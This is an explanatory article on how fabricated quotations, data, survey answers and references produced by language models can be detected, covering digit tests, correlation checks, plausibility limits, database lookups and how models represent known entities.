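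Gupta and Ishihara report that *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found models better at imitating individuals in news articles and emails than in blogs and forums, where styles vary more. Spokespeople's statements also follow firm conventions, so a model may need to know little about the person to write a believable one. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested quotations.

Quotations are also too short to reveal most individual habits. Suppose a writer uses a pet phrase in one sentence out of 20, independently of the other sentences. A genuine two-sentence quotation would lack the phrase 90% of the time, compared with 17% for a genuine 35-sentence review. A program that reliably detects imitations in long reviews could therefore fail on a single quotation. Many invented quotations from the same model would provide more evidence, especially if different speakers kept using the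 same phrase, as in the quotations attributed to Galperin and McSherry.

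## Do invented numbers behave like real data?

A single invented number contains even less evidence of fabrication than a short invented quotation. But data usually come in columns, and a few hundred invented numbers can form patterns that real measurements would not.

People who make up measurements tend to favour certain final digits, avoid repeating a digit and keep the values too close together. Investigators used these habits to look for fraud long before language models existed. Final digits are useful because they depend on tiny differences. In a column of 300 body weights such as 72.4 kg, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about 30 times. If 7 and 8 came last 50 times each and the other digits 25 times each, most readers would notice nothing. The chi-squared test takes the gap between the actual and expected count for each digit, squares it, divides it by the expected count and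 adds up the results:

2 × (20² ÷ 30) + 8 × (5² ÷ 30) = 33.3

If all digits were equally likely, fewer than one column in 1,000 would give a total this high. Genuine data can fail the test too, for example if nurses round blood pressures to the nearest ten.

Other tests check whether published figures can be true together. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) mentions one called GRIM, which applies to averages of whole numbers. If 28 people each give a whole-number rating, their total is also a whole number, so the average can be 5.18 (145 ÷ 28) or 5.21 (146 ÷ 28), but not 5.19.

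### Benford's law and small digits

First digits are not evenly spread. In many collections of numbers, such as town populations, the share that begin with the digit d is close to

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% begin with 9. Steady growth produces this pattern. A town that grows by the same percentage every year takes as long to go from 1,000 people to 2,000 as from 2,000 to 4,000, but it gets from 9,000 to 10,000 much faster. Its population therefore begins with 1 about 30% of the time.

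Benford's law works best for numbers that range from small to very large. It does not apply to patients' ages, numbers that somebody assigned, or adult heights in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1. It is also of little use for later digits, which become more evenly distributed with each place.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text for language models closely followed Benford's law. They then gave six small open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, chosen so that each digit was equally common in the right answers. The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and 8 and 9 were much too rare.

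The preference was stronger when a model answered incorrectly. For each wrong answer, the researchers recorded the first digit that differed from the correct answer. In Mistral-7B's answers, these digits closely followed Benford's law, although the correct answers did not.

Shao and colleagues traced the preference mainly to neurons in the models' last layers that make particular digits more likely. When they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, its share of digits fell in all four models and on all four kinds of problem tested. For Mistral-7B, the share fell from 21.6% to 10.7% on one kind of problem. The change corrected up to 5% of answers, which the researchers take as evidence that the bias causes some errors. But overall accuracy rose or fell by no more than 1.4 percentage points, so the change must also have made many right answers wrong.

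These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they were making mistakes in arithmetic, not inventing records. If larger models have the same preference when they invent data, a Benford test could easily miss it. An invented list of town populations would have about the right share of leading 1s, because the model learned from text containing real populations. The preference would be easier to see in final digits, which should be evenly distributed.

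### A clinical trial that never took place

In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4, now an old model, could fabricate clinical trial data. They asked it for data on two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that deforms the front of the eye, and told it to make one operation give better results. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), the fabricated data covered 160 men and 140 women and favoured one operation. A real trial of 77 people had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery.

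The journal *Nature* asked two biostatisticians, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the data. Wilkinson called such datasets "at least superficially plausible", but he and Lu found three problems. Many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye measurements before the operation did not correlate with those after it.

Wjst, who obtained the dataset, went through it column by column in the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* Most measurements followed a plausible bell curve, and the relation between complications and type of operation was also right. But several columns were wrong on their own. Too many patients were 17 years old, some had planned surgery at weekends, and sharpness of vision took only five values. No values were missing, which hardly ever happens in a real trial. The second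 and third digits of two measurements were also unevenly distributed. Wjst checked this with an ordinary test, since Benford's law does not apply to such data.

Wjst disagrees with one of Wilkinson and Lu's findings because he would not expect vision before this operation to correlate strongly with vision after it. The surgeon replaces the damaged tissue, so the result may depend little on how badly damaged it was. Genuine data from the same operation would settle the question, and Wjst notes that such data would have helped his review.

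The three original researchers later ran a larger test with Wjst and others. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. The datasets failed 103 of 304 checks. Apparently all 12 had names that did not match the patients' sex, first visits at weekends and almost no correlation between measurements. Nine had miscalculated ages, and seven had repetitive final digits.

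The researchers then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding these faults and made 12 more datasets. These failed only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%), and four of the datasets passed as authentic. If every check were a statistical test with the usual 5% threshold, genuine data would fail about 15 of the 304 by chance. The faults in the first 12 datasets therefore reflect what GPT-4o did by default more than what it could do when told what to avoid.

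### Tables that are too tidy

Nobody seems to have repeated the fake trial with a model from 2026. The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from Huang and colleagues. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 write whole papers on language processing, including tables of results from experiments that never took place. The row and column headings were convincing. Three doctoral students looked at 50 tables, half of them invented, and could tell the invented ones from the real ones only moderately well (AUROC 0.66).

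The numbers in GPT-4o's tables were more regular than those in genuine ones. In its tables, 42% of columns rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, compared with 19% in genuine tables. The most common value in a table also made up 20% of its numbers, compared with 11% in genuine tables. Real experiments are less orderly because a method that outperforms others on one test may not do so on the next.

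Genuine tables were about twice as likely as invented ones to contain rows in which one number was the difference between two others. Researchers often add a column that shows how much their method improved on an older one, and the invented tables may have had fewer of these columns. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o subtracted wrongly.

A program that combined these signs with others, such as the shape of the table, detected 93% of the test papers by GPT-4o but only 22% of those by GPT-5.2, while wrongly flagging about 5% of genuine papers in both tests. The program was trained on GPT-4o's papers, so part of the drop may come from other differences in how GPT-5.2 writes papers, not from more realistic numbers. A version that used only features of table shape, such as the number of rows and columns, reached an AUROC of 0.963 on GPT-4o's papers, slightly higher than the 0.950 for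 a version that used only statistics of the numbers.

### Two good columns, no connection

A small example helps explain the dispute about vision before and after surgery. Five patients read letters from an eye chart before and after an operation. The invented data have the same "after" scores as the real data, but in a different order.

| Patient | Before | After (real) | Change | After (invented) | Change |
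|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | +30 | 60 | +50 |
| B | 20 | 30 | +10 | 50 | +30 |
| C | 30 | 50 | +20 | 40 | +10 |
| D | 40 | 70 | +30 | 30 | −10 |
| E | 50 | 60 | +10 | 70 | +20 |

Each column contains the same numbers in both versions, so no test of a single column can tell them apart. The average improvement is also the same, at 20 letters. But the correlation between "before" and "after" is 0.8 in the real version and zero in the invented one.

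Readers can often check this even if a paper publishes only summary figures. The correlation r follows from the variances (V) and standard deviations (SD) of the two columns and of the changes:

r = (V_before + V_after − V_change) ÷ (2 × SD_before × SD_after)

In the example, both columns have a variance of 200. In the real version, the changes have a variance of 80, so the correlation between the columns is (200 + 200 − 80) ÷ 400 = 0.8. In the invented version, the changes have a variance of 400, so the correlation is zero.

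Five patients are too few to prove anything. With 100 patients and a true correlation of 0.8, about 95% of genuine samples would give a correlation between 0.72 and 0.86. If the columns were unrelated, 95% of samples would give a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2. The test is therefore powerful, but only for someone who knows roughly what the correlation should be.

### Simulated survey respondents

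Invented data can also have correlations that are too strong. Companies and researchers now use language models to answer surveys in place of people. They give the model a profile, such as a person's age, sex and education, and ask it to answer as that person would. Real answers to the same questions are often available, so researchers can compare invented and real data more directly than they could for the fake trial.

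Simulated survey answers can have averages close to the real ones while the relations between answers are wrong, according to earlier research cited in *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026). In the researchers' own test, 37 models answered 68 questions about work, using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. Each simulated person's answers varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.79 instead of 1.19, and were too consistent with one another. The researchers also examined seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, that were absent from the real answers. Four of these were statistically significant in the simulated answers, so a researcher who relied on the models could have published four false findings.

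In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) simulated 14,000 European Social Survey participants from 28 countries to measure how closely the answers follow the profile. Profiles explained 19% of the variation in the real answers to 15 questions, but 70% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models mostly gave the answer that was typical of the profile, although real people with the same profile often disagree. Asking a model again produced differences that amounted to only 12% of the variation that profiles leave unexplained in people.

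Suchecki and Florès also estimated how many independent patterns the 15 answers contained. The number would be 15 if no answer were related to any other, and one if a single attitude determined them all. It was nearly ten for people and about five for the models.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real person's answers to 100 questions were from those of the most similar simulated person. They then divided the distances for the least well matched people by the equivalent figure for real people compared with one another. A score of 1 means the simulated group matches real people as well as another sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse.

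They included two simple statistical methods for comparison. One draws each answer independently from the real answers to that question, as in the two-column example, but with 100 columns. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers is related.

| Source of answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
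| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore every relation between answers. The comparison favors the two statistical methods, because they used the real answers and the models had only profiles. Some models that were larger or had more time to reason came close to independent draws or beat them, but none did as well as the copula.

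The models had still learned something about how answers to different questions are related. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the answers to each question to match the real distribution, the models' scores fell to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the first survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the second, better than independent draws. Part of the models' error therefore came from the distribution of answers to individual questions. In invented references, by contrast, the individual fields are usually convincing.

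### Does it help if the model writes code?

A model can also write a program that generates the data. This should avoid some of these faults, because the model only has to describe a distribution and a random number generator draws the values. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models trained to follow instructions tend to repeat the same answer when they should vary it. When the researchers instead asked a model to describe the distribution of answers in a single response, the error against human survey data fell by more than half. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) also recommends post-trained models for estimating how opinions are distributed, but suggests that models without post-training may preserve more of the variety among individuals.

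A random number generator doesn't favour particular digits, and its output varies as much as the program specifies. But the simplest program draws each column separately, so the columns are uncorrelated, which is the fault in the two-column example. This may be why the medical datasets had correlations near zero while the survey answers were too closely related. GPT-4 invented the 2023 trial's data using a tool that can write and run code, but it is unclear how much of the data came from a program. If all of it did, using code did not prevent the odd ages or the uneven digits.

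Including summary statistics from a real dataset in the prompt helps a model make each column realistic on its own. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* reports that GPT-4o produced data close to real surgical records when given such statistics. However, the average and standard deviation of each column don't show how the columns are related.

Adding a relation takes only one line of code. For the eye-chart example, a program could calculate

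after = 50 + 0.8 × (before − 30) + noise

If the noise has 0.6 times the standard deviation of the "before" scores, the two columns will have equal spread and a correlation of about 0.8. The model or its user has to specify the relation and get its strength right. A dataset with 20 columns has 190 pairs, and some relations involve three or more columns. Even the copula in Kumagae and Kaneko's test, which was based on real answers, scored slightly below 1.

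Data generated by code can also follow a law too exactly. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a model write programs to simulate an electrical circuit, then measured the real circuit. They compared both sets of readings with Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. The real readings departed from it by about 0.006 ohms and the simulated ones by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is no more than a computer's rounding error and is more precise than any instrument could be.

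Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot produce valid data for experiments unlike those in their training text. One circuit is too little evidence for such a broad claim. A line of code that adds random noise would remove this fault, but it would not correct the range of voltages. When the prompt described the whole experimental procedure, the program kept all the voltages below 0.3 volts, but the real circuit also operated above that level, where it behaves differently.

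Someone who knows the tests can therefore ask for data that pass many of them. Other evidence lies outside the dataset. Wjst points out that the fake trial would have had no entry in a study registry and no backup data to show an investigator.

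## Can a fabrication be detected by how plausible it is?

Few readers look for a trial's registry entry or its backup data. Most judge a record only by how typical it looks. This is plausibility-based detection, and one can calculate its maximum accuracy.

### The most that a judge can achieve

Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of real and invented records but knows only certain features of each, such as its format and year. Let P(x) be the share of real records that have the features x, and Q(x) the share of invented ones. The judge chooses a set A of features and calls every record with those features invented. The judge is then right about a share Q(A) of the invented records and a share 1 − P(A) of the real ones, so

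accuracy = ½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) − P(A))

The best choice is to put into A every x that is more common among inventions than among real records. Q(A) − P(A) then reaches its largest possible value, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It equals half the sum of all the differences |P(x) − Q(x)|, and

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If 98% of real references and 98% of invented ones have the correct format, the distance for format is 0, and anyone who judges by format alone will be right half the time, however skilled they are.

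Most single features do little to help detect a fabrication. In Naser's data, 22% of the references that matched a real paper used "et al.", compared with 5% of the rest. With a difference of 17 percentage points, a judge who looked only for "et al." would be right at best 58.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two groups.

Features that don't help detect fabrications individually can help in combination. Suppose author A publishes only in journal X and author B only in journal Y, and both are equally productive. If a model pairs the authors and journals at random, each name is as common in its fabricated references as in real ones, so the distance for either field is 0. But half the fabricated references contain a pairing that never occurs in real ones, so the distance for the pair is 0.5 and the best accuracy is 75%. To reach that accuracy, the judge has to know who publishes where, which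 for millions of papers amounts to having memorised a database.

Naser tested how well a program could detect fabricated references from their text alone, without consulting a database. The program used 27 features of each reference, such as the length of the title and the number of authors, and achieved an AUROC of 0.876. For references from models that were not in its training data, the AUROC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.67 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini. The best single feature, the age of the cited work, reached only 0.619.

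These figures probably overstate how well the program detects invented references, because most of the references that Naser labelled as hallucinated were probably real. The matching score also gave 20% of its weight to the authors and 20% to the year, so a real reference with an incomplete author list or no year was more likely to get the wrong label. The program may partly have learned to detect incomplete references.

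### How much does a suspicious feature prove?

Real collections contain far fewer inventions than half. Suppose 2% of the records are invented, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for references on SSRN. The likelihood ratio of a feature is its frequency among inventions divided by its frequency among real records. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a record is invented are the original odds, here 2 to 98, multiplied by this ratio. The figures in the table are illustrative:

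| Finding | Among inventions | Among real records | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the record is invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 98% | 98% | 1 | 2% |
| Mildly suspicious trait | 30% | 10% | 3 | 6% |
| Two such traits, independent of each other | 9% | 1% | 9 | 16% |
| Failed check digit | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 95% |
| Valid check digit | 10% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.2% |

Counting records gives the same answers. Out of 10,000 records, 200 are invented and 9,800 are real. The mild trait appears in 60 invented records and 980 real ones, so only 60 of the 1,040 records with the trait are invented. The check digit fails in 180 invented records and in about 10 real records with typing errors.

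Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. An author with a stock name is also likely to have no researcher profile, so finding both proves little more than finding one.

### Models and people as judges

Xu and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise invalid references. They took 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their study of published papers and showed them one at a time to the 13 models from their main experiment. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The most accurate, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, scored 56%. It rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest, at 27%.

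Such low scores are odd, because guessing should be right about half the time. Reversing Claude's verdicts would have given 73%. If all the answers were usable verdicts, the models on average rejected 70% of the valid references and only about 45% of the invalid ones. Perhaps the fabricated references looked more typical than the real ones, or perhaps the researchers counted unusable answers as wrong. The researchers switched on web search, but through the same settings that may not have activated the companies' own search tools, so the test is weak evidence about a current model that does search.

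Many people don't judge references at all. Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 consistent responses. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Of all 94 respondents, 39 copy reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 70 consider peer review ineffective at catching citation errors. When they come across a suspicious reference, 44% check it privately or ignore it. The sample is small, and actual practice may be worse because people tend to exaggerate their diligence.

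Fabricated references can get through peer review. GPTZero found fabricated citations in 51 NeurIPS 2025 papers, each read by at least three reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Zhao and colleagues found that most apparently fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 275 affected papers at language-processing conferences in 2025, up from 20 in 2024. It suggests that reviewers miss the fabrications because most affected papers contain only a few among many genuine references, and because reviewers can hardly judge references outside their specialty in the time available.

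No controlled test seems to have asked people to sort references alone. The closest evidence concerns answers to general questions. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 people in the United States nine answers each. Three were correct, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong, and language models had written them all. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw three search results, and some ran a search themselves. They rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5:

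| Condition | Correct answers | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search, a slight error lowered an answer's score by only a third of a point, and even the badly wrong answers scored in the middle of the scale. Search about doubled the gap between correct and slightly wrong answers. It probably helped because about 91% of the searches turned up a correct answer, whereas a search for an invented reference to an obscure paper would not find one. Participants who enjoy hard thinking were more confident than others in all conditions, but they were better only at recognising the badly wrong answers.

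Specialists may do better on their own subjects. In an early test, *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, 13 specialists tried to tell ChatGPT's manuscripts from published ones. On each of two less familiar topics, four recognised the generated abstract, and nine did so after also reading the introduction and references. On a very familiar topic, seven recognised it at first and ten after reading the other sections. The references may have helped, but the specialists read them together with the introduction, so we can't tell which made the difference. Five of the 13 also mistook a human-written abstract for a generated one at first.

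### Probabilities and repeated questions

A model's probabilities are another measure of plausibility. A program can average the log probabilities that the model assigned to a record's tokens and flag the record if the average is low. If the model has memorised a paper, each part of the paper's reference has a high probability given the parts before it.

This method separates the records a model remembers from those it doesn't, but many of the records it doesn't remember are real. Suppose a journal numbers its articles from 1 to 5,000 and a model has not memorised a particular article. The model gives every number, including the correct one, a probability of about 1 in 5,000. A genuine reference to this article therefore looks as unlikely as the Holder reference.

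Fabricated references can also look probable. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model that made confident predictions about people who were not in its training data, and sampling at a low temperature makes the most common names even more probable. A program that flags improbable references would miss a fabricated one that names a famous researcher and a leading journal.

Wording causes a further difficulty. "J. Smith" and "John Smith" can be the same answer, but a model divides its probability between them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution called semantic entropy. They sampled several answers to a question, grouped the ones that meant the same and calculated

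H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the answers in group c. If five answers all agree, H is 0. If two agree and the other three all differ, H is 1.33. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues had already tried a similar idea on references in 2023. They repeatedly asked a model who wrote a paper it had cited. The model should name the same people each time if it knows the paper, but its answers are likely to vary if it invented the paper.

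More recent results also suggest that a title is more likely to be real when models repeat it. Real titles recurred much more often than invented ones in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and Naser found the same when one model answered a prompt three times. When Naser compared the ten models, titles that only one model gave matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more.

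Part of this agreement may again come from the lists of papers that some of Naser's prompts supplied. Agreement between related models is also not independent evidence. Of all the titles that either GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano gave, both models gave 54%.

Testing for repetition fails on real papers that a model barely remembers. In Naser's data, 29% of the titles that appeared only once matched a real paper, and a filter that required repetition would have discarded them. The test also fails when one invention is much more probable than the alternatives. Spracklen and colleagues found invented package names that recurred in all ten repeat runs. Similarly, a model asked who wrote a nonexistent paper may give the same prominent name every time.

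These methods are also hard to apply to a finished manuscript. An editor seldom knows which model wrote a reference and cannot see the probabilities it used or its hidden states. The editor could repeatedly ask another model who wrote the cited paper, but if the paper was published after that model's training cutoff, the answers will vary even though the paper is real.

### Looking the record up

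In May 2026, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that looked up the references in 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. For each reference, a program retrieved the record for the cited identifier from PubMed and Crossref, two large indexes, and compared it with the details in the citing paper. After filters removed false alarms, the program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four contained it, and as an error if the work existed under another identifier.

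The program checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The fabricated references often looked convincing. In a 2025 paper on diverting urine after surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the program could check were fabricated. They suited the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

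The program's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it called fabricated may be real, or roughly four in every million references checked. Judging by plausibility would be far less precise, because the audit found only one fabrication per 24,000 references. At that rate, even a record that failed the check digit test in the table above would have a 96% chance of being real.

According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the researchers did not estimate how many fabricated references the program missed, and they excluded more than 28 million references that had no PubMed identifier. Fabrications are probably more common in that group, since many fabricated references have no identifier or a dead one. The audit's rate for late 2025 works out at about 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues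 searched for titles with or without an identifier and put the rate in the same archive at 0.27% in August 2025, about 20 times as high. The excluded references probably explain much of the gap, although the methods also differ in other ways.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes two critics. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, wanted more detail about how the researchers' AI-assisted approach worked, while noting that they had tested it on 500 records. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, thinks a bigger problem is inaccurate or biased citations of real papers, which this kind of lookup cannot find.

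### Why do lookup tools raise so many false alarms?

Other tests of automatic checking have produced far more false alarms than the *Lancet* audit. *CiteAudit* compared several systems on two sets of references. For the first set, the researchers made false references by altering real ones. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the false references and rejected none of the 3,586 genuine ones. The second set came from actual manuscripts and other online sources, where references are often incomplete or unusually formatted. In this set, GPT-5.2 caught 78% of the false references but also rejected 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine ones. The researchers noticed that commercial models do not reliably search even when told to, so some of these verdicts may have been based on how plausible the reference looked.

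*CiteAudit*'s own system, which extracts the details, searches the web and consults Google Scholar in separate steps, did much better on the second set. It caught 95% of the false references and rejected 5% of the genuine ones. In this set, 14% of the references were false, and 75% of the references the system rejected were false. If only 2% of the set had been false, the same error rates would mean that 27% of the rejected references were false.

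In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 to be problematic. The last column of the table follows from the other two:

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
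|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |

A flag from any of these tools is weaker evidence than the mildly suspicious trait in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 3. HalRef flagged genuine references about as often as problematic ones, so its flags did not help distinguish the two. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' errors to mistakes in reading references from PDF files, incomplete details and gaps in the databases. The sample was small, at three documents. Some of the 33 references were also real works with a wrong DOI or journal, so the table does not measure how well the tools detect entirely invented references.

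A pass is more informative than a flag. RefChecker passed only one of the 33 problematic references but 35 of the 71 genuine ones. If 2% of references were problematic, only about 0.1% of those that passed would be. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same pattern in the tool SourceVerify. Four people rated 288 references, and every reference the tool had verified was real, including those it had verified with an error. The tool failed to confirm 17 references that the raters judged real, each with at least one faulty detail, such as a wrong year or an altered title.

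But some fabrications can pass an automatic check. İlter found two that carried the correct identifier of the real work they distorted. One cited a 2023 paper on Self-Refine, a method by which models revise their own answers, but invented the author list and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that checks only the identifier would confirm this reference. İlter's first automatic check classed only five of the 13 fabrications as missing or mismatched, and the other eight as partial matches because their titles closely resembled real ones.

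### Real works missing, invented works listed

A search may fail because the work does not exist, because the database does not cover it, or because the search itself went wrong. Workshop papers, theses and technical reports are often missing from the large indexes, and İlter had to identify 19 such works by hand. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of models that advise orthodontists, therefore sorts citations into verified, not retrievable and not assessed. A citation is "not assessed" if the request failed before the database returned a result. A program can also misread a reference before it searches. İlter's software ran identifiers together with the text after them and mistook fragments of tables for references. Largely because of these errors, the first audit gave a rate of 17%, compared with 0.14% after correction.

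Databases can also list works that do not exist. Google Scholar extracts the reference lists of the papers it covers, and when it cannot match a reference to a document, it may create an entry for the cited work. It marks the entry as a citation and provides no abstract or full text, but it counts citations to the entry as it does for any other work. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian aarontay (2025) describes a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so people may have introduced the error.

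When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find this paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to the web page of a different article that cited the nonexistent one. The paid version sometimes found a post that exposed the error, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not seem to create entries for works they cannot find, but they may link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title if their matching rules are too loose. A program that relies on the link will then report a match.

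Such entries would also have affected the *Lancet* audit. It used Google Scholar as one of its four databases, so it would not have counted an invented reference as fabricated if Scholar already listed it.

Looking for an article in the exact place its reference names is a more reliable check. Xu and colleagues examined a reference to a 2018 article on using thermal images to detect tampered computer chips. Several papers cited the article, but it appeared in Google Scholar only as a citation. The volume and page in the reference did not match the journal's records for that year, and the journal's archive contained no such article.

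Some academic search tools prevent fabricated references instead of detecting them. As aarontay explains, such a tool can give every document in its database a code and have the model cite documents by code alone. An ordinary program then checks that each code belongs to a document the tool retrieved and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never writes the author or title, so it can't invent them, though it can still misdescribe what the document says.

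### Deciding what to check first

A weak sign can still help someone decide which records to check first. In the example with 10,000 records, checking the 1,040 with the mildly suspicious trait would uncover 60 fabrications, compared with about 21 in a random sample of the same size. Naser estimates that screening references by their text could reduce database lookups by 40% to 60%.

However, the databases in Naser's own study typically answered in 1.2 seconds per reference, so skipping half of the searches saves little time. The references that a program skips are also the ones that look most typical. In the example, 140 of the 200 invented references lack the suspicious trait and would escape detection.

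The order in which references are checked matters more once the automatic search is over and people have to settle the remaining cases. Software flagged 2,530 references for Xu and colleagues, and 16 research assistants took about a month to check them, finding 739 invalid. The assistants could have started with likely inventions, such as references with stock names or a page number on which no article begins, but they would still have had to check the rest.

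A paper's other references may be a better guide to whether a reference is fabricated than how plausible it looks. In İlter's audit, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers with a combined 530 references, a rate of about 2%, compared with about 0.02% in the other 48 papers. Comparing the two worst papers with the rest exaggerates the contrast, but finding one fabrication is still a good reason to check the whole list. *HalluCitation Matters* adds that when software flags several references in a row, the cause is rarely a matching error. This guide has limits too, because 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references.

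A sign that helps detect fabrications may also stop working when models change. Huang and colleagues trained a detection program on papers invented by GPT-4o, but it missed most of those invented by GPT-5.2.

Using such signs as proof would mostly harm honest authors. Little-known researchers, small journals and very recent papers can look suspicious. If an editor rejected every reference with the mildly suspicious trait, 980 of the 1,040 rejected references would be real.

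## How do models represent known and unknown entities?

Researchers who run an open model can record its hidden states as it processes a question, which an editor with only the finished manuscript cannot do. Those states differ clearly between names common in the training text and names rare or absent there. Researchers call anything with a name an entity, such as a person, a city or a scientific paper. They have studied athletes, songs and cities much more than papers, so many of their findings apply to references only by analogy.

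### How a model recalls a fact

In a question about the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, his name is split into several tokens, none of which identifies him on its own. In the early layers, attention moves information from the first tokens of the name to the last one, whose hidden state comes to represent the whole name. Other parts of these layers add information about him to that state. In later layers, some attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) carry an attribute, such as his team, from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

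Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this sequence in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence about an entity it knew and saved the hidden state at one token and layer. Then they ran it on the same sentence with an unknown name and put the saved state in the same place. If the model now predicts the first entity's attribute, the saved state carried the information. Suppose the attribute is a player's team, and the model scores the correct team 4 points above another team in the original run and 3 points above it after the swap. The swap has recovered 75% of the difference.

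Two of the later heads extracted attributes for several types of entity. For Kawhi Leonard, one of them raised the scores of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, but also of "Niagara". For the German town of Detmold, the same head raised the scores of "Westfalen", the region, but also of "Lancaster" and "Volkswagen". These heads seem to promote words associated with a name, whether or not they are correct, which may help explain why a model's wrong answers usually sound plausible for their subject.

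### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a hidden state rarely stands for one concept. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers, and that they use many more directions than there are numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state x as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

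x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is its strength and b is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. The training penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many directions:

loss = (distance between x and its copy)² + λ × (number of directions used)

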